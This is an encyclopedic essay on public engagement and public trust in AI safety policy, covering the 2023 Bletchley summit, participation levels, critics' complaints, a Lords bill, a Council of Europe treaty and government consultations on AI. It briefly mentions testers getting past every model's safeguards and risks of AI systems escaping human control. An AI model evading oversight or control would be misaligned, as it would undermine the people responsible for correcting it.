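# Public engagement and public trust in AI safety policy

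## The Bletchley summit and the meaning of engagement and trust

Public engagement is any organised exchange between decision makers and members of the public, from a published leaflet to a binding vote. Governments have long used it in planning, health and environmental policy, and more recently in policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They often give public trust as the reason. Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, institution or system that could let one down. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments said they wanted to foster public trust, but critics soon complained that the public had no part in the summit's work.

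### The summit and what it produced

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister, decided in the summer of 2023 to bring governments and AI companies together to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. His representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, later explained the timing to a UK parliamentary committee, saying that money had poured into AI over the previous eighteen months and that the public and policymakers had begun to pay attention.

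The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Alan Turing and others broke codes in the Second World War. Officials had planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some were government leaders and ministers, and the rest came from AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from universities and civil society groups, and from international bodies such as the United Nations.

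The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines this as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the best in existence at the time. The standard rises as models improve, so the leading models of 2023 no longer qualify. The organisers concentrated on misuse, for example by an attacker who gets a model's help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other forums, though participants raised these anyway.

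On the first day, the governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's list of signatories, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), names the European Union and 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, though press reports differ on the number. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. In the non-binding declaration, the signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to each develop their own policies in response.

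The UK also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a public body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its work: evaluating advanced models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also states that the Institute does not regulate, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

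The governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. The writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Later editions are titled *International AI Safety Report*. On the second day, participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

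The public could follow all this from outside. The guide lists three items under public engagement: a question-and-answer session with Clifford on X on 2 October, another with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on LinkedIn on 16 October, and a livestream of the keynote speeches.

### Levels of participation

Practitioners' standard scale for how much influence such events give people comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2022), a professional body for those who run consultations and similar exercises. It sorts engagement into five levels, each with a goal and a promise to the public. The promise is more useful than the goal for judging an authority afterwards.

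At the lowest level, *inform*, the authority promises only to keep people informed with balanced and objective material. The AI Security Institute did this in December 2025 with its Frontier AI Trends Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the Institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation, but could still get past the safeguards of every system in some form.

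To *consult* is to ask for views on a proposal while keeping the power to decide. In IAP2's wording, the authority also promises to listen, acknowledge concerns, and report how the public's input influenced the result, though officials sometimes forget part of this promise. In 2023, Australia's industry department consulted the public on its discussion paper *Supporting Responsible AI*. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that it received 510 submissions.

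An authority that *involves* people works with them from start to finish. It promises that their concerns will be directly reflected in the options it considers, and that it will tell them what difference they made. In its founding plans for the AI Safety Institute, the UK government outlined something similar. The tools the institute might build included platforms through which people could take part in training models and assessing their risks. Whether such a platform counted as involvement would depend on how early people joined and whether anyone reported back to them.

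To *collaborate* is to treat the public as a partner in drawing up options and choosing between them, and to promise to use its advice as far as possible. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that drew broad support. This is only a loose example of collaboration, because Anthropic framed the question and kept control over what it released.

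At the top level, *empower*, the authority hands over the decision and promises to carry it out. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counts nearly 40. One Kansas measure puts a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. These votes gave the public real power, but more than half the measures began as citizen initiatives, so in many places voters took a decision that no authority had offered them. The votes also settled whether a town gets a data centre, rather than how safe an AI model has to be.

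The higher levels are not inherently better. IAP2's Australasian branch treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and the level of public concern about the decision. A government that promises only to inform the public, and does so, has kept its word. But the Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out that the model shows each level at its best and leaves out broken promises. Participants in IAP2 Canada's review, *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, wanted stronger promises and had doubts about the words "consult" and "empower".

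By this standard, the Bletchley livestream counts as informing the public. The two online sessions were closer to consultation because officials invited views as well as questions, but the guide contains no promise to report what those views changed.

### The public, affected groups and civil society

The UK government's summary of the run-up, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), went further and described an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". The government's partners were organisations such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, an industry association. The guests at the 24 events came largely from business, the media, charities and research, though ministers also met community groups. Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, used almost the same phrase in Parliament a week after the summit. Both descriptions group together people whom it is useful to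 distinguish.

The general public is everyone, including the many people who belong to no organisation with a view on AI. Few of them take part without being invited, so organisers who want to hear from them use surveys or select participants by lottery. An open call for comments is a poor substitute. When Colombia's science ministry asked for views on its AI roadmap, it received 73 responses. Aaronson and Moreno found that 42 came from academia and only one from someone they could class as an individual.

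Affected groups are people who bear more of a decision's effects than others do, such as illustrators whose pictures train a model or benefit claimants whose cases a model sorts. In Joliet, Illinois, where voters restricted data centres in November 2026, Mother Jones describes Black and Latino residents who had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucking. IAP2's core values, which the State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation* reprints, start from the belief that people affected by a decision have a right to take part in making it. A random sample of a whole country can easily miss affected groups, so an exercise that represents the public well may still fail them.

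Organised civil society consists of charities, campaign groups and similar bodies. They have staff, expertise and the time to read a draft, and they often speak for people who have none of these. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, knows much more about the subject than a randomly chosen citizen. But its staff are specialists with a position, and the public did not choose them.

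The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance places the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and some forty others under "academia and civil society", but it has no heading for members of the public. In the UK government's *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, Donelan presented the Fringe, a separate programme of events, as a way for broader society to make itself heard. Officials also noted a suggestion, made at the pre-summit events, that citizen engagement was central to gathering representative information.

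### Trust and trustworthiness

The governments at Bletchley wrote of trust mostly as something to increase. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has long argued that the aim should instead be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and withholding trust from the rest. She distinguishes trust, which people give, from the trustworthiness of those who receive it, which she breaks down into competence, honesty and reliability. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him a great deal and would have been better off trusting him less.

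People can therefore misplace their trust by relying on an unsafe system, or misplace their distrust by refusing a diagnostic tool that works, which may harm their health. A campaign that advertises the benefits of AI encourages both groups to trust it more without making the systems any safer. Some guests at the pre-summit events wanted roughly that, and told the UK government that more communication about benefits would address fears that were holding back adoption. O'Neill advises institutions to become trustworthy and then give people evidence they can use to check. One passage in the Chair's Summary comes close to this, reporting that participants told the UK government that decisions on AI safety would need proper evidence behind them to keep the public's trust.

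Her advice is harder to follow for frontier AI than for a bank or a hospital, because very few people can assess a model for themselves. In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and the UK government conceded that no one outside those companies, including governments, could verify the results. So most people have to judge AI through an intermediary, such as a testing body or a newspaper, and they need to know whether that intermediary deserves their trust.

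### Four objects of trust

"Trust in AI" can refer to at least four things. A person may trust an AI system to do a given job properly, the company that makes it to be honest about dangers and put safety before sales, or a regulator to be competent and independent. They may also trust the government's official position on how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. The AI Security Institute is hard to place in this list because it informs the government's position but does not regulate. Someone can therefore believe all its findings and still doubt that anybody will act on them.

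An imaginary nurse in Leeds in December 2026 drafts letters with a chatbot and finds it reliable. She does not trust Anthropic, which makes it. In September she read LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, which cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the two still worked closely together, but this did not persuade her. She does trust the medicines regulator, which oversees the scan-reading software at her hospital. She also believes Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

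Her attitudes are consistent, but they affect one another. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to Burnham in which the Institute judges that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". If the nurse believes this, she has a reason to rely on her chatbot less. A colleague who dismisses the warning as politics may go on trusting the chatbot but trust the Prime Minister less. Burnham wants both kinds of trust. The guardrails he proposes in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include telling the public about the risks and making them confident that AI is a force for good. How far he can achieve both depends on what the risks turn out to be.

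## Why critics said the Declaration left the public out

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, is just over a thousand words long and uses the word "public" four times, to refer to public trust, public services, public sector capability and the public good. It never mentions the public as people who might take part in something. Critics soon complained that the public was missing, though they meant different things by this, and the complaint with the most signatures came out two days before the Declaration.

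### The wording

In the opening paragraph, the signatories welcome international efforts to "foster public trust and confidence in AI systems to fully realise their potential". The last five words give their reason for wanting trust, which is that AI's benefits will not arrive if people distrust it and so do not use it. The signatories mean trust in AI systems, rather than in the companies that build them or the governments that oversee them. The sentence only praises work that others have already begun, so it commits nobody to anything. The sentence before it affirms that AI should be trustworthy, so the signatories were not asking people to trust bad systems. But they did not say how an ordinary person could find out which systems deserve trust.

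The UK government's summary of the summit records a partial answer. Participants agreed that governments should take the lead in building public trust, and that this "requires clarity about the technology itself". The ministers present offered the State of the Science report as a source of that clarity. On this view, people distrust AI largely because nobody has explained it well, and scientists can fix that. A clear explanation would help some people, but it would do less for someone who already understands how her bank's lending model works and objects to the bank using it.

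Later in the Declaration, the signatories affirm that everyone has a role in keeping AI safe, and list who they mean: countries, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia. A generous reading of "civil society" could include the public, but the UK government used that term for organisations in its guest list.

The Declaration uses "inclusive" six times, more often than "public", but usually to describe relations between countries or who benefits from AI, rather than who decides about it. The signatories want an "inclusive global dialogue", but the only participants they name for it are existing international forums. They come closest to promising engagement when they say that cooperation between countries "should endeavour to engage and involve a broad range of partners as appropriate". That promise would be hard to break, because "endeavour" requires only an attempt and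 "as appropriate" lets each government decide when to make one. The rest of the sentence is about helping developing countries build up their own capacity in AI.

IAP2's participation spectrum pairs every level of engagement, even the lowest, with a promise to the public. The Declaration contains no such promise. Its signatories chose no method of public engagement, made no one responsible for it and set no date for it; the only date they set was for their own next meeting, in 2024.

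The Declaration is vague about nearly everything else too. It says that human rights, fairness and privacy need attention, but not who should attend to them. It sets out almost no procedures, so the lack of one for engaging the public is weak evidence that its drafters thought little of the public. The public's absence from the list of actors is better evidence, because adding "the public" would have taken two words and bound nobody.

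### Criticisms of the text

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* collected comments from seventeen experts for journalists on the day of the Declaration. Only Marc de Kamps, who works on machine learning at the University of Leeds, asked for public engagement. He wrote that the communique was unspecific about how governments would reach its goals, and "not explicit enough about the need for engagement with the public". Several others also found it vague. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, for example, saw principles for cooperation but no roadmap.

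He did not say what kind he wanted or on which questions, and the rest of his comment is mostly friendly. He thought the government was right to take on the risks of AI without ruling out any research, and he hoped the new AI Safety Institute would help start a broad discussion about AI's effects on society. His half-sentence complaint correctly identifies a gap in the text, but he did not argue that the gap matters.

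Some of his fellow experts also discussed the public, but their comments all fall under *inform* on the participation spectrum. Anthony Cohn, also at Leeds, wrote of an urgent need to educate people about AI's risks and limitations, while Rashik Parmar, who runs the professional body for IT, thought the Declaration's positive tone would help build trust. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London came closer to de Kamps's view when she warned that national priorities often overshadow the needs of people at risk of marginalisation, but her remedy was also education.

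A group of academics writing in The Conversation made the argument that de Kamps had left out. Before the summit, they had worried that the theme of "safety" would turn AI regulation into technical problems for experts in government and industry. They partly retracted this after seeing the Declaration, because the signatories had gone well beyond catastrophic risks and listed transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and several other concerns. But they objected that the list was muddled. Privacy is arguably a human right already, fairness is surely part of ethics, and human oversight is a process rather than a value. The signatories had not explained what the terms meant, or which should come first when they conflict.

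The listed values often conflict. For example, a hospital that wants to check whether its diagnostic software works equally well for patients of every ethnic group needs to record patients' ethnicity, which some would rather keep private. A statistician can tell the hospital how much less reliable the check becomes with each patient who refuses, but her training gives her no special authority to say how much privacy patients should give up for a fairer system. The academics concluded that turning the listed values into regulation requires informed and wide democratic participation, and that experts, including those employed by big technology companies, should advise on it but not decide which values matter most.

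This argument is convincing about why engineers should not settle such questions alone, but less so about who should settle them. Parliaments rank values all the time, and an elected government could reply that its presence at Bletchley already represented the public. To show that the public should also take part between elections, the academics need a further premise, perhaps that hardly anyone chooses a government for its AI policy, or that companies have easier access to ministers than voters do. They hint at the second when they say that Rishi Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, which lasted nearly an hour, may have added to a sense that the tech sector was over-represented. They also claim that democratic control has historically been the best way to make technology serve the common good, but give no examples.

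### Criticisms of the summit

More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023. They were objecting to the summit itself, since the Declaration did not appear until 1 November. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, by Adam Cantwell-Corn, quotes the letter at length. He worked for Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. It organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and some members of the House of Lords, according to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*.

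The letter's signatories called the summit a "closed door event" at which the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited", and they complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. They also thought the agenda focused too much on remote existential risks and too little on people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. They saw the two problems as connected, since the companies whose systems were under discussion were also helping to shape the rules.

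The harms listed in the complaint about the agenda were real and remain so. But "remote" is harder to defend now that a British Prime Minister has told a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. The outcome in 2023 was also less narrow than the signatories had feared. The Declaration covers bias, privacy and deceptive content as well as catastrophe, and summit participants called for equally urgent action on current harms and frontier risks.

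The complaint about the guest list differs from de Kamps's. The letter demands an equal seat at the table for the communities most exposed to harm, and a wide range of expertise. Kate Bell of the TUC objected that unions and wider civil society had not been properly represented. These are claims on behalf of affected groups and the organisations that speak for them. A government could have met them in full by inviting fifty more unions and charities, without consulting any randomly chosen citizens. The Open Rights Group would presumably answer that the signatories "represent the interests of millions of people". That is plausible for a trade union with elected officers and dues-paying members, but more doubtful for a small campaign group.

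Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, wanted the government to involve the general public through citizens' assemblies and online deliberation of the kind used in Taiwan. Before the summit, he asked the minister for AI how the government planned to involve people in questions about AI and its impact on society. He reported the answer in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*. The minister cited a survey for the national AI strategy with over 400 responses, a consultation on AI regulation with views from over 400 individuals and organisations, and engagement before the summit. Holmes pointed out that the only parts of this open to the public were the question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

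He is right about the sessions, because the livestream let people watch but not take part. The two consultations drew 400 replies, which is few for a country of nearly 70 million, but as with Colombia's roadmap, who replied matters more than how many did.

Some of the civil society guests at Bletchley also had complaints. Twelve organisations and individuals, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, signed a statement that appears in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. Most of it concerns regulation. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones, and they did not want companies to assess themselves. But they added that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, so their views were those of "a limited few" and could not stand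 in for the communities that AI affects. The AI Now Institute had also signed the open letter, so being invited had evidently not changed its view of the guest list. The presence of charities is therefore a weak defence of the summit, because some of them said they could not represent those communities.

### How far the replies succeed

The Declaration was a first diplomatic text on frontier AI, and China and Saudi Arabia signed it along with Canada and Germany. Some of the signatories might have refused to sign if it had obliged them to consult their citizens. Even the academics in The Conversation thought bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, and they saw cooperation with non-democratic states as one of the main difficulties ahead.

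This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a binding duty, but it explains the list of actors less well. The same governments accepted wording on human rights, accountability and civil society, and where they expected to differ, they wrote that approaches may vary with "national circumstances". They could have added the same qualification to a line about public engagement. Perhaps one delegation proposed such a line and another refused it, which would make the reply much stronger, but governments negotiate these texts in private. Diplomacy also does not explain the programme of events that the UK ran at home.

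Another defence is that there was no time. According to the UK's summary, participants saw a "narrow window" for action because companies would release considerably more powerful models the following year. Sunak had decided on the summit only that summer, and a full citizens' assembly usually takes many months to plan and run. This excuses the lack of a large exercise beforehand, although Connected by Data convened a small one, the People's Panel on AI, in the week of the summit. It does not explain why the signatories planned nothing for afterwards, since a promise to consult the public before the next meeting would not have delayed anything at Bletchley.

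The UK government could also point to the discussions that the Royal Society, techUK and others hosted before the summit. These partly answer the open letter, because they included people and subjects that the summit had little room for, but they do not answer Holmes's criticism. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) summarises one such event, a private roundtable where humanities and social science academics met officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

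Officials received advice there similar to what de Kamps said a few weeks later. The roundtable's summary calls for "consistent public engagement" to find out what benefits people want from AI, such as better social housing or food systems, and to shape the policies meant to deliver them. It also warns that ineffective engagement on genetically modified crops had created a backlash. Participants thought similar mistakes with AI could leave people feeling hesitant about policy and shut out of it. The government may cite this roundtable as evidence that it engaged widely, but the experts at the meeting were telling it to engage the public.

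Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote the fullest defence of the Bletchley summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argues that governments and companies failed to hold this kind of conversation when the internet was young, and that everyone now suffers cyber attacks as a result. He says Bletchley started the conversation for AI, and that the alternative was no summit at all rather than a better one. He adds that critics who expected a binding agreement had misunderstood an event that was "more a conference than a summit".

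Martin's comparison works against people who thought the summit worthless, but the critics here mostly thought it was worthwhile but badly designed, and that its hosts should have invited other people. Martin largely agrees with them about the guests. On whether the right people were there, he writes, "Obviously part of the answer here is of course not", since the necessary dialogue is far bigger than a hundred or so guests. He also worries that tech giants could capture regulation, and that talk of existential risk could draw effort away from present dangers. But when he discusses inclusion, he means governments such as those of Nigeria, Brazil and India, which will want more of a say, and he does not mention their citizens.

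Together, the replies are a fairly good answer to the criticism that the Declaration included no binding duty and that no mass exercise took place before the summit. They do not address the lack of even a mild commitment for the years after the summit.

### Explicit wording in a bill and a treaty

On 22 November 2023, three weeks after the summit, Holmes proposed a commitment of his own in a private member's bill, which is a bill from an individual member of Parliament rather than from the government. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. Clause 6 would have required the Authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" about the opportunities and risks of AI. The Authority would also have had to consult the general public, and anyone else it thought appropriate, on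 the best ways to carry out that engagement, taking account of what other countries do.

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, Clause 6 names a body, uses the word "must" and includes the general public as a party in its own right. The duty to consult people about the method is unusual, because authorities normally choose the method themselves and then invite people to use it. If the Authority had done nothing, someone could have asked a court to make it act.

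Yet the clause is weaker than it looks. It doesn't define "meaningful" or set a deadline. The Authority would not have had to publish what people said, or explain what difference it made, which IAP2 expects even of an ordinary consultation. The public's right to engagement would also have depended on the Authority existing. Ministers would have had to set it up through regulations, and they could later have dissolved it without asking the public, since they had to consult only those they considered appropriate.

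Hansard's *Second Reading* records that Holmes called clause 6 "probably the most important clause in the Bill" at the bill's second reading on 22 March 2024. He asked how there could be trustworthiness without public engagement. By O'Neill's definition there could be, since a system can be competent and its makers honest even if nobody consulted the public, but engagement might help people to find out whether they are. Holmes thought government consultations should attract millions of responses, which software could now analyse. Few other speakers took up the subject. Lord Empey, a Northern Irish peer, said the public had "a right to know what legislators think", which is about informing the public rather than consulting it.

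Viscount Camrose, the minister replying for the government, discussed the proposed Authority, the testing schemes for new products, the requirement for companies to appoint an AI officer, the labelling of AI products and intellectual property, but did not mention public engagement. His general objection was that laws made too early could be ineffective, disproportionate or soon out of date. That is a reasonable worry about technical rules for a technology that changes every few months, but it is hard to see how it applies to consulting the public, which might be most useful while the rules are still open. Holmes had attached the public engagement duty to the Authority, which the government did not want, so the government rejected the duty along with it.

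Clause 6 then passed the Lords as Holmes had written it. Peers skipped the committee stage in April, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and gave the bill its third reading on 10 May. In the short debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024), Holmes said it was illogical to follow such a successful summit with only a voluntary code. Camrose repeated that the government did not support the bill, and cited as progress a new web page informing the public what each regulator was doing about AI. For Labour, Lord Leong supported the bill's principles and promised that a Labour government would urgently introduce binding regulation.

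The bill went to the House of Commons but was never debated there, and it fell when Parliament dissolved for a general election at the end of May. Holmes introduced the same text again on 4 March 2025, under the new Labour government, as Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK*. Westminster Brief shows that the bill got no further than its formal first reading. It lapsed with the parliamentary session, so Clause 6 has never become law. Labour's own bill had not appeared by March 2026, when *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, complained that there had been no consultation on one either. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses, was still asking for AI legislation and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

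International law contains a weaker commitment to public consultation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. It opened the treaty for signature on 5 September, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Under Article 19, each state that joins "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are duly considered through public discussion and consultation with a range of interested parties.

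The phrase "shall seek to ensure" obliges a state to try. A state might claim to have complied after holding one poorly attended hearing, but could not easily do so after holding none. The article lets each state decide which questions are important and what form the discussion takes, and outside guidance is limited. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the treaty but warns that the report is not an authoritative interpretation. A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, before Article 19 applies to it. A conference of the member states then follows up on how they apply the treaty.

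Article 19 still goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, and its history partly supports the diplomatic defence of the Declaration. Negotiators spent two years on the treaty, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). They came from the Council's 46 member states, the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina but not China. Civil society groups took part as observers. These governments, most of them democracies, had more time than those at Bletchley, and they agreed to write public discussion into the treaty. But their wording is so flexible that it is difficult to believe a non-binding version would have driven anyone away from Bletchley.

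### Seoul and Paris

At Bletchley, summit participants listed eight more ambitious ideas to revisit at later meetings, including giving voluntary commitments legal force and requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. Public engagement was not on the list. The nearest item was equity, meaning that as many people as possible should benefit from AI and be safe from its harms.

The public does appear in one document from the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were made by companies rather than governments. Each company agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models. This commitment is voluntary and requires only disclosure, so a company can keep it by explaining that the public takes no part. But it does list the public separately from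 civil society.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the governments that signed the closing statement recognised a need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on how to govern AI. "Multistakeholder" has the same weakness as Bletchley's "broad range of partners", because a government can satisfy it by including only companies, universities and charities. The Paris organisers had consulted the public before the summit, though no earlier declaration required them to. The UK, which had started the series of summits, did not sign the statement.

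## Written consultations on AI risk

In a written consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a set of questions, invites anyone to reply by a deadline, and reads the replies. Governments often use this method for AI, partly because it is cheap and sometimes required by law. US agencies, for example, have had to invite comments on new regulations since 1946. Written consultation belongs at the *consult* level of the participation spectrum, so the government owes respondents an account of what difference their replies made.

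In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno compare three of these exercises. In 2024 the United States asked whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and let anyone who has them run or alter it. Australia consulted on responsible AI in 2023, and in early 2024 Colombia consulted on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. For each country, Aaronson and Moreno asked how and when the government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. They conclude that all three governments failed to respond to citizens' concerns, though their evidence for this is stronger for the US and Colombia than for Australia.

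### Questions, background material and deadlines

Officials often draft too many questions. The US agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused by the detail. Canada had a similar problem in October 2025, when its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted on a new AI strategy. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) reports over 11,300 respondents. Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that they gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average respondent answered fewer than six.

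Consultation questions can be slanted in ways that are hard to spot. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* summarises Canada's questions, which included how to accelerate the safe adoption of AI and how to "scale up Canadian AI champions". Another question was about trust and safety, but someone who thought Canada should adopt AI more slowly had to say so in reply to questions that assumed adoption should speed up.

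A consultation also has to give people enough background to answer. Colombia's science ministry finished its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, then left it out of the announcements on its website and social media. One respondent had trouble finding it. Australia did much better. It provided a discussion paper, further reading and links to earlier consultations, although Aaronson and Moreno thought the material assumed some knowledge of AI governance.

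None of the three governments advertised widely. Alan Davidson, who ran the NTIA, announced the US consultation at Washington think tanks, and the agency posted a notice in the Federal Register, the official government gazette, which few people read unless their work requires it. Australia also held twelve roundtables and town halls with 549 participants, more than the number who sent written submissions. The Australian government released no details of who attended, so outsiders cannot check whether the events reached different people from those who wrote in.

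Deadlines also affect who replies. Colombia allowed nine days, and its ministry posted the call on social media when only five remained. Canada allowed a month and refused to extend it, although the reports from the government's own expert task force came out months later than planned, as Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Human rights groups made the same complaint in an open letter. The letter's organisers then ran a rival consultation, which was open until mid-March 2026, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

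Canada gained little by hurrying its consultation. The government had wanted to publish its strategy by the end of 2025 but released it on 4 June 2026, seven months after the consultation closed, so allowing another month for replies would not have delayed it.

### Who replies

The table sets the three consultations beside four others. The rates use approximate national populations for the year of each consultation.

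| Consultation | Open | Submissions | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, AI roadmap | January to February 2024 | 73 | 1.4 |
| United States, open model weights | February to March 2024 | 326 | 1 |
| Australia, responsible AI | June to August 2023 | 510 | 19 |
| United Kingdom, AI regulation white paper | March to June 2023 | over 400 | 6 |
| United States, AI Action Plan | February to March 2025 | over 10,000 | 30 |
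| United Kingdom, copyright and AI | December 2024 to February 2025 | over 11,500 | 165 |
| Canada, AI strategy | October 2025 | over 11,300 | 270 |

Colombia received more replies per head than the NTIA, despite its nine-day window and missing document, so the length of the window cannot fully explain the difference in response rates. The subject probably matters more. Model weights are an obscure topic, whereas the British copyright consultation concerned the livelihoods of musicians, writers and illustrators. Australia's consultation coincided with the final report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to respond.

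They also stress that less than one per cent of each population replied. That is true, but it is an odd standard, since one per cent of Australians would be more than 260,000 people and a well-drawn survey needs only about a thousand. The more serious problem is that respondents choose themselves. To reply, a person has to hear about the consultation, have time and care about the subject. They also have to believe that somebody will read the reply, which may deter a great many people. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 per cent of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

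Australia published 447 of its 510 submissions; the rest were confidential. The published ones came from 161 individuals, 106 firms, 66 universities and research groups, 65 non-profits, 30 trade associations, 5 government bodies and 14 others. The text of *Lost in Translation* gives different shares for some of these groups, but these counts add up to 447. Academics dominated the responses in Colombia, where nearly 80 per cent of respondents listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise.

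Aaronson and Moreno describe the US respondents as insiders, although the figures look more democratic, with 241 of the 326 comments coming from individuals and only 30 from firms. The individuals who commented were not necessarily typical citizens. Of the 241, 81 gave no name, though some mentioned their work, such as "systems engineer" or "artist". The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, which suggests a community with a stake in the outcome.

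Canada's AI consultation drew a large response, but not a representative one. Individuals made up 83 per cent of respondents, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. Of those who named their industry, 35 per cent worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity, a far higher share than in the Canadian workforce. Respondents were a little more representative by province. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that 39 per cent came from Ontario, about its share of the population, and 20 per cent from British Columbia, well above its share. If IT workers are more likely to reply than people in other jobs, collecting more replies in the same way would not correct the imbalance, but choosing people by lottery would avoid it.

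Self-selection does less harm when officials want information rather than a measure of opinion. An insurer may notice that a proposed definition would cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that point is equally valid however many people make it. The Australian government made sensible use of its consultation when its response took up suggestions from the US software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Self-selection becomes a problem when a government or newspaper counts the replies and presents the result as the view of the public.

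### How software sorts the replies

Traditionally, analysts read a sample of the replies to a consultation, list the common themes, and train a team to mark them in every reply. The final report ranks the themes by how often they appear. The process takes months for a large consultation, so governments have begun to use language models.

The UK government's tool is called Consult. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written by the government team that built the tool, describes three steps. First, the software groups all the answers to a question by topic and proposes a long list of themes. Officials working on the policy then add, edit or remove themes until they are satisfied. Finally, a language model assigns each answer one or more themes from the agreed list. Officials see the totals on a dashboard and can open the original answers.

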